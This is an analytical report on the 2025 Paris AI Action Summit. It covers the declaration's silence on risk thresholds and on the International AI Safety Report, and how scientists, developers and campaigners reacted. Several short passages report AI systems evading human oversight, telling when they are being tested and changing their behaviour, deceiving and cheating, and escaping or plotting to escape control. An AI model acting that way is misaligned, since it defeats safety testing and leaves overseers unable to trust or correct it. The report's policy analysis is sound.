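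The British government presented it more boldly, saying in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Both co-chairs of the Paris summit, France and India, had signed the ministerial statement and so had agreed to the plan. Of the 27 countries that signed it, 21 later signed the Paris declaration, as did the EU. The declaration contains no thresholds, no proposals for thresholds and no new date. Transformer had pointed out this gap when it published the leaked draft, but the final text did not fill it.

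In the meantime, the OECD did some work on thresholds, running a public consultation and a survey of experts between August and October 2024. It invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part. Schuett and colleagues report that most participants wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them, and they didn't want companies or governments to set them alone. Most also thought that a company should disclose publicly when its model crosses a threshold. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds, how many levels there should be, and how much weight to give to the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues accept that the questions may have led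 participants to assume they were.

Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division and had signed the Ditchley statement, presented the survey on 7 February 2025 at a two-hour official side event of the summit. The OECD and the British AI Safety Institute organised the event at a university campus outside Paris, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and nuclear regulation, among others. The chair of the safety working group in the summit's track on trust helped introduce the event. The declaration had barely changed since the leaked draft of 30 January, so an agreement at this event would probably have come too late to affect it.

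The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion that ended without agreement. Aviation regulators can require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet set such a limit for frontier AI, because there are few past incidents to count and the same model has thousands of uses. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. They did see a consensus emerging among developers, who tend to set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The paper closes with open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

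These difficulties partly excuse the governments. Experts who could not agree on how to set a threshold were unlikely to give 27 ministers a finished list in nine months. But the ministers had asked only for proposals, and the Paris declaration could have moved the date or given the task to the safety institutes in a single sentence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that The Future Society and its partners called for roughly this in January 2025, when they asked the summit and the institutes for a roadmap towards concrete thresholds.

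Nobody had the job of reminding governments of the proposals. Paragraph W3 named no one to collect them, and the summits had no secretariat that might have done so. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) recommended a small semi-permanent team, and meetings between summits to track progress on earlier promises. Bengio and Yi Zeng, who had both signed the Ditchley statement, were among its co-authors.

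The plan was still unfulfilled long after Paris. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from September, still calls the subject an "emerging area". There has been some progress outside the summits. Schuett and colleagues point out that thresholds are central to the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

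The companies' Seoul pledges came closer to what the scientists wanted than anything the governments signed at the summits. The companies pledged to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, the pledges are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies, including all three from China, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

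### Shared benefits, China and open models

On some subjects the scientists and the Paris signatories wanted the same thing. At Ditchley the scientists hoped that cooperation would let "humanity share in its benefits", and at Beijing they called for "broad access to the benefits of AI technologies". The Paris declaration's help for developing countries fits these aims, as does its larger number of African signatories. Similar goals had appeared at the earlier summits, and nobody in the series opposed them, but Paris gave them more prominence. However, the IDAIS statement from Beijing calls in the same sentence for preventing the spread of the most dangerous technologies and for broad access to AI's benefits, and the Paris declaration includes only the call for access.

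The scientists could also welcome China's signature. Chinese officials had attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the ministers' discussion on safety, but MLex reported at the time that China was "not part of the agreements". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that China had not ruled out taking part in future, and it signed in Paris. But the United States, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign in Paris, so the Bletchley Declaration remains the only one of these texts that both countries agreed to. It is also the one that describes frontier risk as potentially catastrophic, so strong wording did not by itself keep either country away.

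The two agendas diverge on open models. The Paris signatories wanted solutions "focusing on open AI models". The Ditchley statement, in the text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, extends registration to open-source copies and mandatory shutdown to all copies. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model, so shutting down every copy would probably be impossible, and a register of them would be difficult to maintain.

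The conflict would mainly concern open models near the frontier, though. Ditchley's registration requirement would apply only above a capability threshold, and most of the open models that a health ministry or a small company might want to adapt would presumably fall below it. The Paris phrase also continues "in compliance with countries frameworks", so a state that required registration could still have signed. But the scientists wanted controls on open models near the frontier, and the Paris declaration has a general preference for openness with no exception for dangerous capabilities.

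A more basic objection is that the scientists' demands are the wrong yardstick. An essay published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the move away from Bletchley's agenda as progress, from speculative long-term risks to problems that people already have, such as job losses and monopolies. On this view, the empty Paris column in the table reflects better priorities. The argument would be more persuasive if the declaration had promised much on the problems it did choose. Under the same three-class rule, consumer protection and intellectual property would count only as acknowledged, since they appear in a list of subjects for "global reflection". For jobs, there is a network to gather knowledge. The declaration promises little on present harms, so a lack of room can't explain its omission of frontier risk.

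### Safety work outside the declaration

France, the summit's host, was setting up an AI safety institute while circulating a declaration that mentioned none. On 31 January 2025, the day after the date on the leaked draft, it inaugurated the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which is roughly what the scientists had asked for in their tenth demand. INESIA brings together the state cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and two other public bodies. One of these two, the national testing laboratory LNE (2025), had by its own count carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

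*The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada among the countries besides France that had launched institutes. All four signed the Paris declaration. The declaration also omits a new ranking of the security of AI systems, meant to guide choices in high-risk settings, which the French government includes in its list of the summit's results.

At Bletchley, too, a smaller group of governments went further than the declaration. On the second day they agreed that they had a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier models takes place, according to a UK government press release. Bletchley's result in the audits row would be better if the table counted side agreements. A table of declarations therefore misses some of what governments did, and it can also make their record look better than it is, as the "stated intention" for risk thresholds at Seoul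 does. For this reason the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) treats finding a commitment and checking whether anyone kept it as separate tasks, and the table above does only the first.

Still, where work takes place affects who hears about it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British security think tank, describes how participants hastily organised presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Velasco and colleagues recall that governments at Seoul had secured promises from the companies to present those frameworks at the Paris summit.

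## Why did the silence on the International AI Safety Report matter?

The Paris declaration could easily have mentioned the International AI Safety Report. The Report recommends no policies, so welcoming it would not have committed anyone to anything, and a French minister had co-signed one of its forewords. The omission meant that the governments that had asked for the Report gave no collective response when it arrived. The scientists still published a second edition a year later.

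### What the Report was

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that the countries present had agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. As host, it commissioned Bengio to chair the work and supplied the staff. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits the report to summarising existing research on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, with no recommendations on policy or regulation. The report would complement work at the UN and the OECD.

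An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), credits 96 experts. They include an advisory panel with one nominee each from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. France nominated Guillaume Avrin, from its national coordination office for AI, and the United States nominated an official at the Department of Commerce. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had signed the Ditchley statement. Of the 30 countries, 24 later signed the Paris declaration.

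All four convenors of the Ditchley dialogue worked on the Report, Bengio as chair and Russell, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers. Hinton was also an adviser. People from outside IDAIS worked on it too, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. Companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu AI reviewed the text.

The British government says the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, inspired the Report. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. By contrast, Bengio's experts had full discretion over their text, and the Report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of any government that supported it. This protected the scientists from political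 pressure but left governments free to ignore their findings. A summit declaration was the obvious place for governments to show that they accepted those findings.

### What the Report found

The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, and focuses on the most advanced ones. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any single model.

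Some malicious uses, such as fraud with imitated voices and fake sexual images, were already common. The evidence on weapons was newer. In tests of planning for biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium" in response. But making such a weapon still took considerable expertise and resources, and much of the relevant research is classified. AI systems had also found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own, but the experts could not tell whether this would help attackers more than defenders.

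Malfunctions range from false medical advice and biased decisions to loss of control, which the Report defines as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In January 2025, experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause this, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to need attention anyway. Researchers had seen AI systems make modest progress in abilities that loss of control would probably require, including ways of evading human oversight.

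Much of this disagreement comes from a more basic one about how fast AI will advance. The experts could not rule out either slow or extremely rapid progress. The Report therefore describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lead them to adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late. For example, the experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done well on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note telling readers about the progress.

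The chapters on systemic risks cover jobs, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and another chapter covers open models. Most of these subjects are also in the Paris declaration, so the drafters could have cited the Report to support their own programme without mentioning weapons or loss of control. The Report would have been less useful on information integrity, the one risk the declaration names, because it found only limited evidence on how common or effective AI-driven manipulation of public opinion is.

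### Why people expected a mention

Governments had already promised to use the Report. In paragraph 2.2 of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed that they would draw on such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate" gave them wide discretion, and the promise covered their own policies, not whether they would mention the Report at the next summit. But eight of the ten countries, including France, went on to sign the Paris declaration.

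The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific. In paragraph W2, ministers, including those of France and India, noted the report's interim version, looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France", and resolved to work together on future reports like it.

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, then raised expectations further. In their foreword to the Report, she and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, described it as laying the foundation for important discussions in Paris. On the day it came out, she praised the scientists and said that their work must continue in the long term, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, included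 the finished Report in its list of what to expect from the summit.

In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott, an academic in New Zealand, complains that the declaration "doesn't even mention" the International AI Safety Report. Torchio thought it telling that governments made no substantial safety commitments so soon after the Report was published.

### Where Bengio presented it in Paris

Bengio presented the Report in Paris at least twice, neither time in the Grand Palais, where the summit took place. He first presented it on Thursday 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a university, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He went well beyond the text, calling for heavier regulation and saying that he feared humanity could disappear within ten years. The article's picture caption wrongly describes the Report itself as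 pushing for tighter regulation. An official who saw only such coverage could easily have mistaken a literature review for a call for regulation.

The other presentation was on 11 February, the day of the leaders' session, when the think tank Renaissance Numérique held a conference at a law firm in partnership with Microsoft and others. The programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, gives Bengio, the Report's chair, ten minutes to speak. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) records that he stressed that the Report "doesn't make any recommendations". The panel that followed, with speakers from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI safety institute and the Partnership on AI, agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of a global scientific consensus on AI risks. The Report had been commissioned to help with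 that problem.

The claim that the organisers also moved the Report to a back room comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, which doesn't identify the room or the session. A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, similarly complains that the summit "sidelined" the Report's scientists, and says that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". All three commentators wanted the summits to keep their focus on safety, so they are not neutral on the question.

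Other accounts give the Report a more prominent role at the summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it was "presented at the AI Action Summit", and *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British trade association techUK, lists the Report's publication as one of four key developments. Neither identifies a session that covered it. The summit's working track on trust had also covered the Report, but mostly in the months beforehand.

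The French Foreign Ministry's official programme, *AI Action Summit* (2025), outlines a forum in the Grand Palais on 10 February, the leaders' session on 11 February, and more than 100 events elsewhere. It lists no session on the Report, but it lists hardly any individual sessions. An OECD calendar places the main safety events outside the Grand Palais, including a two-day conference at the OECD's headquarters and a meeting about safety research on 9 February. The complaint therefore fairly describes how prominent the Report was, but only one participant's account supports the claim that there was an actual back room.

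### Why the drafters may have left it out

Timing does not explain the silence well, although the Report came out on 29 January and the leaked draft of the declaration is dated the next day. The drafters had known since the Seoul summit that the Report was coming, and ministers there had welcomed the forthcoming final version eight months before its publication. France had a copy early enough for Chappaz to help write a foreword. According to the Council of the European Union, EU officials were still commenting on drafts of the declaration after the Report came out. The drafters could have added a sentence mentioning the Report without studying its 200 pages.

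Lack of space is not a convincing explanation either. The declaration is short, but it mentions the African Union's AI strategy, the G7's Hiroshima process and a forum in Thailand. The difficulty of getting many countries to agree may well explain the lack of firm commitments on safety. The policy expert Jessica Galissaire told Euronews (2025) that the search for a common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". But this does not explain why the declaration leaves out the International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations and which 24 of the signatories had helped to oversee.

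A preference for the UN is a more plausible explanation for the silence. Paragraph 4 of the declaration backs a new UN scientific panel on AI and asks for governance efforts that avoid "duplication". Hersey reported on 4 February that the drafts were giving UN systems prominence at the expense of the OECD. The Report, which a British government office administered, could look like such duplication, especially to the 34 signatory states without a nominee on the Report's panel. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* criticises the absence of 119 countries from all the main international AI initiatives, and a UN panel would address that problem better than the Report could.

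But the Report and the UN panel were not really rivals in February 2025, when the UN panel did not yet exist. The UN had a nominee on the Report's own panel, and the British government had said that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact would help decide the Report's permanent home. The declaration also acknowledges the OECD and the G7, which have far fewer members than the UN. Its signatories could have welcomed the Report and asked the UN panel to build on it.

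The remaining explanation is French scepticism. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Some of the Report's own experts would have agreed that loss of control was implausible. But the Report describes growing evidence of biological and cyber risks, so citing it in the declaration would have been hard to reconcile with Bouverot's remarks. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* calls the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". The Report proposes no rules, so the contrast is odd, but it may reflect how people at the summit saw the Report.

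The organisers appear to have regarded the science as a stage that the earlier summits had dealt with, which is milder than hostility. The press kit credits Bletchley with starting work towards a scientific consensus, then says "the time has come" for technical solutions and common standards. The declaration also emphasises solutions.

Neither the leaked draft nor the EU's copy mentions the Report, and there is no sign that anyone removed a reference to it from an earlier draft before 30 January. Most likely, the organisers saw no reason to mention it because they had moved on from Bletchley's work and looked to the UN for the next assessment. Chappaz's foreword makes it less likely that France omitted the Report to keep attention off it.

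### What the silence cost

Most directly, the silence meant that the summit did not renew the report's mandate. At Seoul, ministers had resolved to support future reports, and the Paris declaration neither replaced nor extended that promise. Britain had agreed to keep providing the staff until the countries involved found "a suitable long-term international home", with Bengio as chair for 2025. The summit could have set a date for choosing that home. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) still traced the mandate of the series to the countries that had met at Bletchley.

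The silence also hurt the Report's standing among people who were not at the summit. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He was talking about the whole summit, and the Report documents much disagreement. But it also identifies questions on which researchers broadly want progress, including what risk thresholds would be sensible, which ministers had promised at Seoul to work on. Because the declaration does not refer to the Report, a reader would not learn from it that governments had a common list of open problems.

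Singapore tried to correct the impression left by this silence. On 26 April 2025 its government held a scientific conference on AI safety, to which Tegmark contributed, and the resulting research agenda builds on the Report. Although Singapore had signed the Paris declaration, which ignored the Report, this is one of the clearer cases of a government using it.

The report's length and the late arrival of translations may have limited its readership as much as diplomacy did. According to AI for Good's summary, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain summed up their reaction as "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read"). The British government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish translations of the executive summary to its web page on 18 February, a week after the summit ended.

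### The later editions and the UN panel

In October 2025, less than a year after the report, the scientists issued a "Key Update" on advances in AI capabilities and their implications, according to the *International AI Safety Report* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. An important result from o3 had arrived between the report's writing and its publication, which made a strong case for shorter and more frequent reports.

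The second edition was published on 3 February 2026, shortly before the next summit, in India. It involved more than 100 experts, and 29 countries nominated members of its panel, one fewer than in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses more than its predecessor on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This focus is closer to Bletchley's original commission, which the summits had already moved away from.

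Some of the second edition's findings are also firmer. The first edition reported that one company had raised its estimate of biological risk. By the second, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to a press release carried by Vietnam Investment Review (2026). Some models could also tell when they were being tested and change their behaviour, which makes safety testing less reliable. The Beijing signatories had drawn a red line against AI systems deceiving regulators for much the same reason.

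Government reactions to the second edition were warm but general. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in the same press release that it provided a strong evidence base "to take the right decisions", but did not name any of those decisions. The Report set out to inform decisions and leave them to others, so its authors may not mind, but such general reactions make its influence hard to measure.

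The UN General Assembly did not establish the panel that the Paris signatories preferred, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, until August 2025, six months after the summit. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, much like Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The main difference is that the panel presents its findings to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives governments a regular occasion to discuss them, whereas Bengio's report depends on each summit's host to give it a place on the programme.

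## How did scientists and AI developers react?

Critics often called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but they had different opportunities in mind, and some would probably have disliked one another's ideal declaration as much as the real one. Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, meant a chance to deal with the risks of the most capable models. Three academics at Oxford meant a chance for democracies to agree on regulation, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch meant a chance to resist the large technology companies.

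### Scientists from the dialogues

Stuart Russell, Bengio and Max Tegmark, three signatories of the Ditchley statement, publicly criticised the summit or its declaration. Russell was the harshest. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, he called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The final declaration hardly differs from the draft, so his objection applies to both. The missing description of frontier risk matters more to his argument than any single recommendation from the dialogues.

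Bengio was more polite. In a post on X, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he praised the discussions of innovation in health and the environment, but said these promises would come true only if governments were realistic about the risks of frontier models. His main complaint was that science showed major risks were close enough for leaders to take them "much more seriously", and the summit had not done so. When he presented the International AI Safety Report in Paris on 6 February, The Sun reported, he had already said that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing".

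Tegmark objected that the declaration "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, as Knott reports in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* reports that Tegmark also said the weak wording had led countries not to sign. This complaint is odd, because the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, had itself called on countries not to sign. The institute found the text extremely vague and lacking in ambition, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

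All three critics work in North America. Two Chinese signatories of the Ditchley statement, Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, also spoke in Paris, at an event run by China's AI safety body. According to Knott, Yao spoke seriously about studying and reducing hazards, and suggested more AI scholarships for the developing world. Zeng said the UN could help to coordinate other international initiatives. Both suggestions are close to the Paris declaration, and Knott's notes contain no criticism of it from either man. They may have had none, or they may not have wanted to attack a text that their government supported.

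Fu Ying, a former Chinese official now at Tsinghua University, had a "testy exchange" with Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. But she too wanted countries to manage the risks together, and said tension between the United States and China was making it harder to develop AI safely.

A year later Bengio and Russell were more worried. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio said several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that he pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. Russell returned to Paris in February 2026 for a conference on safe and ethical AI, where he described AI agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

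### Other researchers and campaign groups

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to the programme as much as to the declaration. In his commentary for RUSI, he writes that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. He had expected France to respect the Bletchley process while changing its priorities, and he admits that he underestimated how fast politics was moving.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake for the next summit to return to safety, as Tegmark and Amodei both wanted. In his view, a summit that tried to cover extreme risks, economic growth and social harms together would set their advocates against one another and produce weak results on all three. He preferred a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models, starting with Britain and the United States and later including allies. Countries on good terms with both China and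 the West, such as Singapore, could act as go-betweens. He also expected a narrow process to suit Washington better, because it would need less regulation of everything else. The drawback is that far fewer countries would take part, at least at first, and the French organisers had complained about this kind of exclusion.

Transformer, whose writer was also in Paris, repeats Ó hÉigeartaigh's account that the Report was discussed in a back room and says this was "quite literally" true. But in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ó hÉigeartaigh says the discussion took place in "a little hotel room offsite".

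In a post also included in Mowshowitz's collection, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, compared the summit to an imaginary version of the 2015 Paris climate conference. The hosts rename it the "Energy Action Summit", invite the fossil fuel industry, raise millions for fossil fuels, ignore the IPCC's reports and adopt an agreement that never mentions climate change. The comparison fits the omission of the Report and of frontier risk well, but it fits the guest list less well. AI companies had also attended Bletchley, and nobody there took their presence as proof that the summit was a sham.

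People who worked on testing AI had narrower complaints. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. According to Knott, speakers at a workshop on the safety institutes called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and thought companies should have presented their safety procedures there for outsiders to criticise.

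Campaigners wanted governments to prepare for much more powerful systems. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complained to Transformer that the draft did not mention superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, although the heads of leading companies admitted that it could end all life on Earth. Encode, a youth-led group, had hoped for enforceable commitments and was alarmed by the "conspicuous erasure of safety risks" from the agreement.

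The forecaster Peter Wildeford had a mixed reaction. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he is glad that the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, and he criticizes it for ignoring risks that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. He also thinks its concern with energy is misplaced, because a ChatGPT query uses about as much energy as two minutes of YouTube. He welcomes the new safety institutes, the public-interest partnership Current AI, and the money that France raised for AI. His main reservation about the institutes is that France and India had mostly joined up existing bodies without giving them new resources.

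Campos and Touzet, also writing for RUSI, were more hopeful than most on this side. They found evidence at the side events that research on managing AI risks had advanced over the previous year, and they welcomed Britain's refusal to sign.

### What the developers said and signed

Amodei's statement for Anthropic thanks the French government and lists three top priorities for the next summit. The first is keeping democracies ahead in AI so that authoritarian states cannot use it to dominate others militarily. This would require closer control of the supply chain, including chips and the machines that make them. The second is security, including both misuse, such as building weapons, and the risks of powerful systems acting on their own. The third is the labour market, where he wanted governments to measure AI's economic effects and eventually ensure that everyone shares in the gains.

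Amodei's views on security were close to the scientists'. He cited the International AI Safety Report, and he wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the dangers. That covers much of the scientists' demand for audits, though he did not ask for registration, red lines or a fixed share of research spending. His first subject, however, is hard to reconcile with the dialogues, in which Chinese and Western scientists proposed common controls. Tegmark told a conference before the summit that a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, was a "suicide race", according to Knott's notes. He and Amodei both thought the summit had neglected the danger, but he opposed the race altogether, while Amodei wanted one side to win it.

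Amodei warned that AI could resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. As of December 2026, nobody could judge the forecast exactly, because he gave no test for when AI has reached that level and his outer limit was still some years off.

OpenAI (2025) published its statement on 7 February, before governments had adopted the declaration. The company welcomed the summit's "wider focus on opportunities and innovation" and promised to keep the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. It also wrongly called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments and the EU agreed to.

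The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the EU in the newspaper Le Monde to create better conditions for AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. OpenUK's *Academics and industry leaders Paris AI summit wishlists* (2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that growth required letting "innovators innovate" and developers develop. Fox News reported that at the summit he praised the American vice-president's speech against excessive regulation. OpenAI executives told a reporter that leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centres built than about safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, and Altman did not present this as a problem.

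In Paris, where governments were writing a common text on AI, OpenAI's chief spoke publicly mostly about growth. But in June 2026 he told G7 leaders at Evian not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and asked governments for global standards, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". His speech, published as *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), also named inaccurate answers, deepfakes, changes to work, energy use and the digital divide as risks. The last four correspond closely to subjects in the Paris declaration. Weapons and loss of control appear in neither the speech nor the declaration. Pichai wanted governments to rely on existing laws where possible and to fill the gaps.

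Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the discussions had been "really useful" and that the world should embrace AI's opportunities while reducing its risks. Mowshowitz reads this as a very polite expression of alarm. That may be reading too much into two sentences, although Transformer reported that Hassabis had warned around the same time that AGI might be only five years away.

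Mistral, a French developer that the summit promoted, had the least reason to criticize it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Axios that Europe and the world needed to adopt AI faster. Fortune (2025) reported that he and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also signed an open letter asking for "new global public goods in AI", including public data sets and incentives to build small models. The closest Meta came to a position was in remarks by Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist. He said at the summit that governments should support open-source AI, according to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*. He had called AI regulation "medieval" at a science conference before the summit, according to Knott.

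The companies' signatures are easier to compare than their statements. The table uses the Élysée's first list of signatories, the partners named in Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), and the founding members named in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path*.

| Developer | Paris declaration | Current AI | Sustainable AI coalition |
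|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no | no | no |
| Google | no | funder | no |
| Hugging Face | yes | supporter | member |
| Meta | no | no | no |
| Mistral | no | chief executive as "champion" | member |
| OpenAI | no | no | no |

A company that did not sign did not necessarily object, since the organisers may never have asked it to. OpenAI also had an indirect link to Current AI through its board member Fidji Simo, who backed the project as head of the delivery company Instacart. Still, the developers that joined most readily released or hosted open models, and openness was the part of the declaration that most directly helped their business.

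### People who welcomed the change

The clearest approval came on 13 February in *The Paris AI Summit*, where John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusion and especially work. They suspected the safety agenda of serving large companies, which can afford to comply with strict rules that would keep smaller competitors out. They credited the declaration with promoting cooperation while letting countries regulate in their own ways. They regretted that the American and British refusals to sign had shown how far democracies were from a common approach.

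The economist Acemoglu (2025) found the summit's attention to what people want from AI "like a breath of fresh air" at a time when Silicon Valley and the American government were calling for acceleration. He was praising the discussions he had heard rather than the declaration.

Mitchell Baker, who chaired Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, welcomed the change in attitudes towards open models. She wrote for Mozilla that governments at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, but that many people in Paris saw openness as essential to safety. Baker sat on the summit's steering committee, so she was partly assessing her own work. She is right that the emphasis changed, but the declaration contains no argument about whether openness makes frontier models safer.

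Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, defended the summit more modestly. She told Axios that the right people were in Paris having the right conversations about safety and responsibility, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. Her organisation is on the Élysée's first list of signatories. Her defence would apply to almost any well-attended summit, but it explains why some participants felt more positive about the summit than readers of the declaration did.

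### Critics who wanted more on present harms

Another group thought the summit had chosen roughly the right subjects but done too little about them. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, welcomed Current AI and the arrival of AI's environmental cost in international politics. But in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they objected to the idea that Europe needs ever larger models, nuclear power to run them, and fewer rules. They also refused to join the French coalition on sustainable AI because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations. They joined a different coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations.

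Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, attended the summit as delegates. In their statement, they supported the French plan for public-interest AI but predicted that it would fail unless governments also confronted the dominance of a few firms. They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, and the prominence of military AI on the agenda alarmed them. Axios reported that Christy Hoffman, who leads the union federation UNI Global Union, warned in remarks prepared for the summit that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years.

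David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address real-world harms, and that the summit should have talked more about unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique thought that "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without shared definitions. She said the signatories had only promised to keep talking about fundamental rights.

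Some scientists questioned the whole effort to build ever larger models. According to HEC Paris, Michael Jordan of Berkeley and Inria opened the science conference of 6 and 7 February by attacking the race to build the biggest language model as a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream". Safety researchers also disliked the race, but Jordan objected to it because he thought it was unworkable.

### What the wording can settle

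The best case against the declaration is that governments had described specific dangers at Bletchley and planned work on thresholds at Seoul, then dropped both in Paris without replacing them, while developers were predicting AGI within a few years. This argument does not depend on Russell's word "negligence". The best case for the declaration is that the earlier summits had concentrated on one group of risks, and Paris gave attention to rights, jobs and the environment, which concern far more people today.

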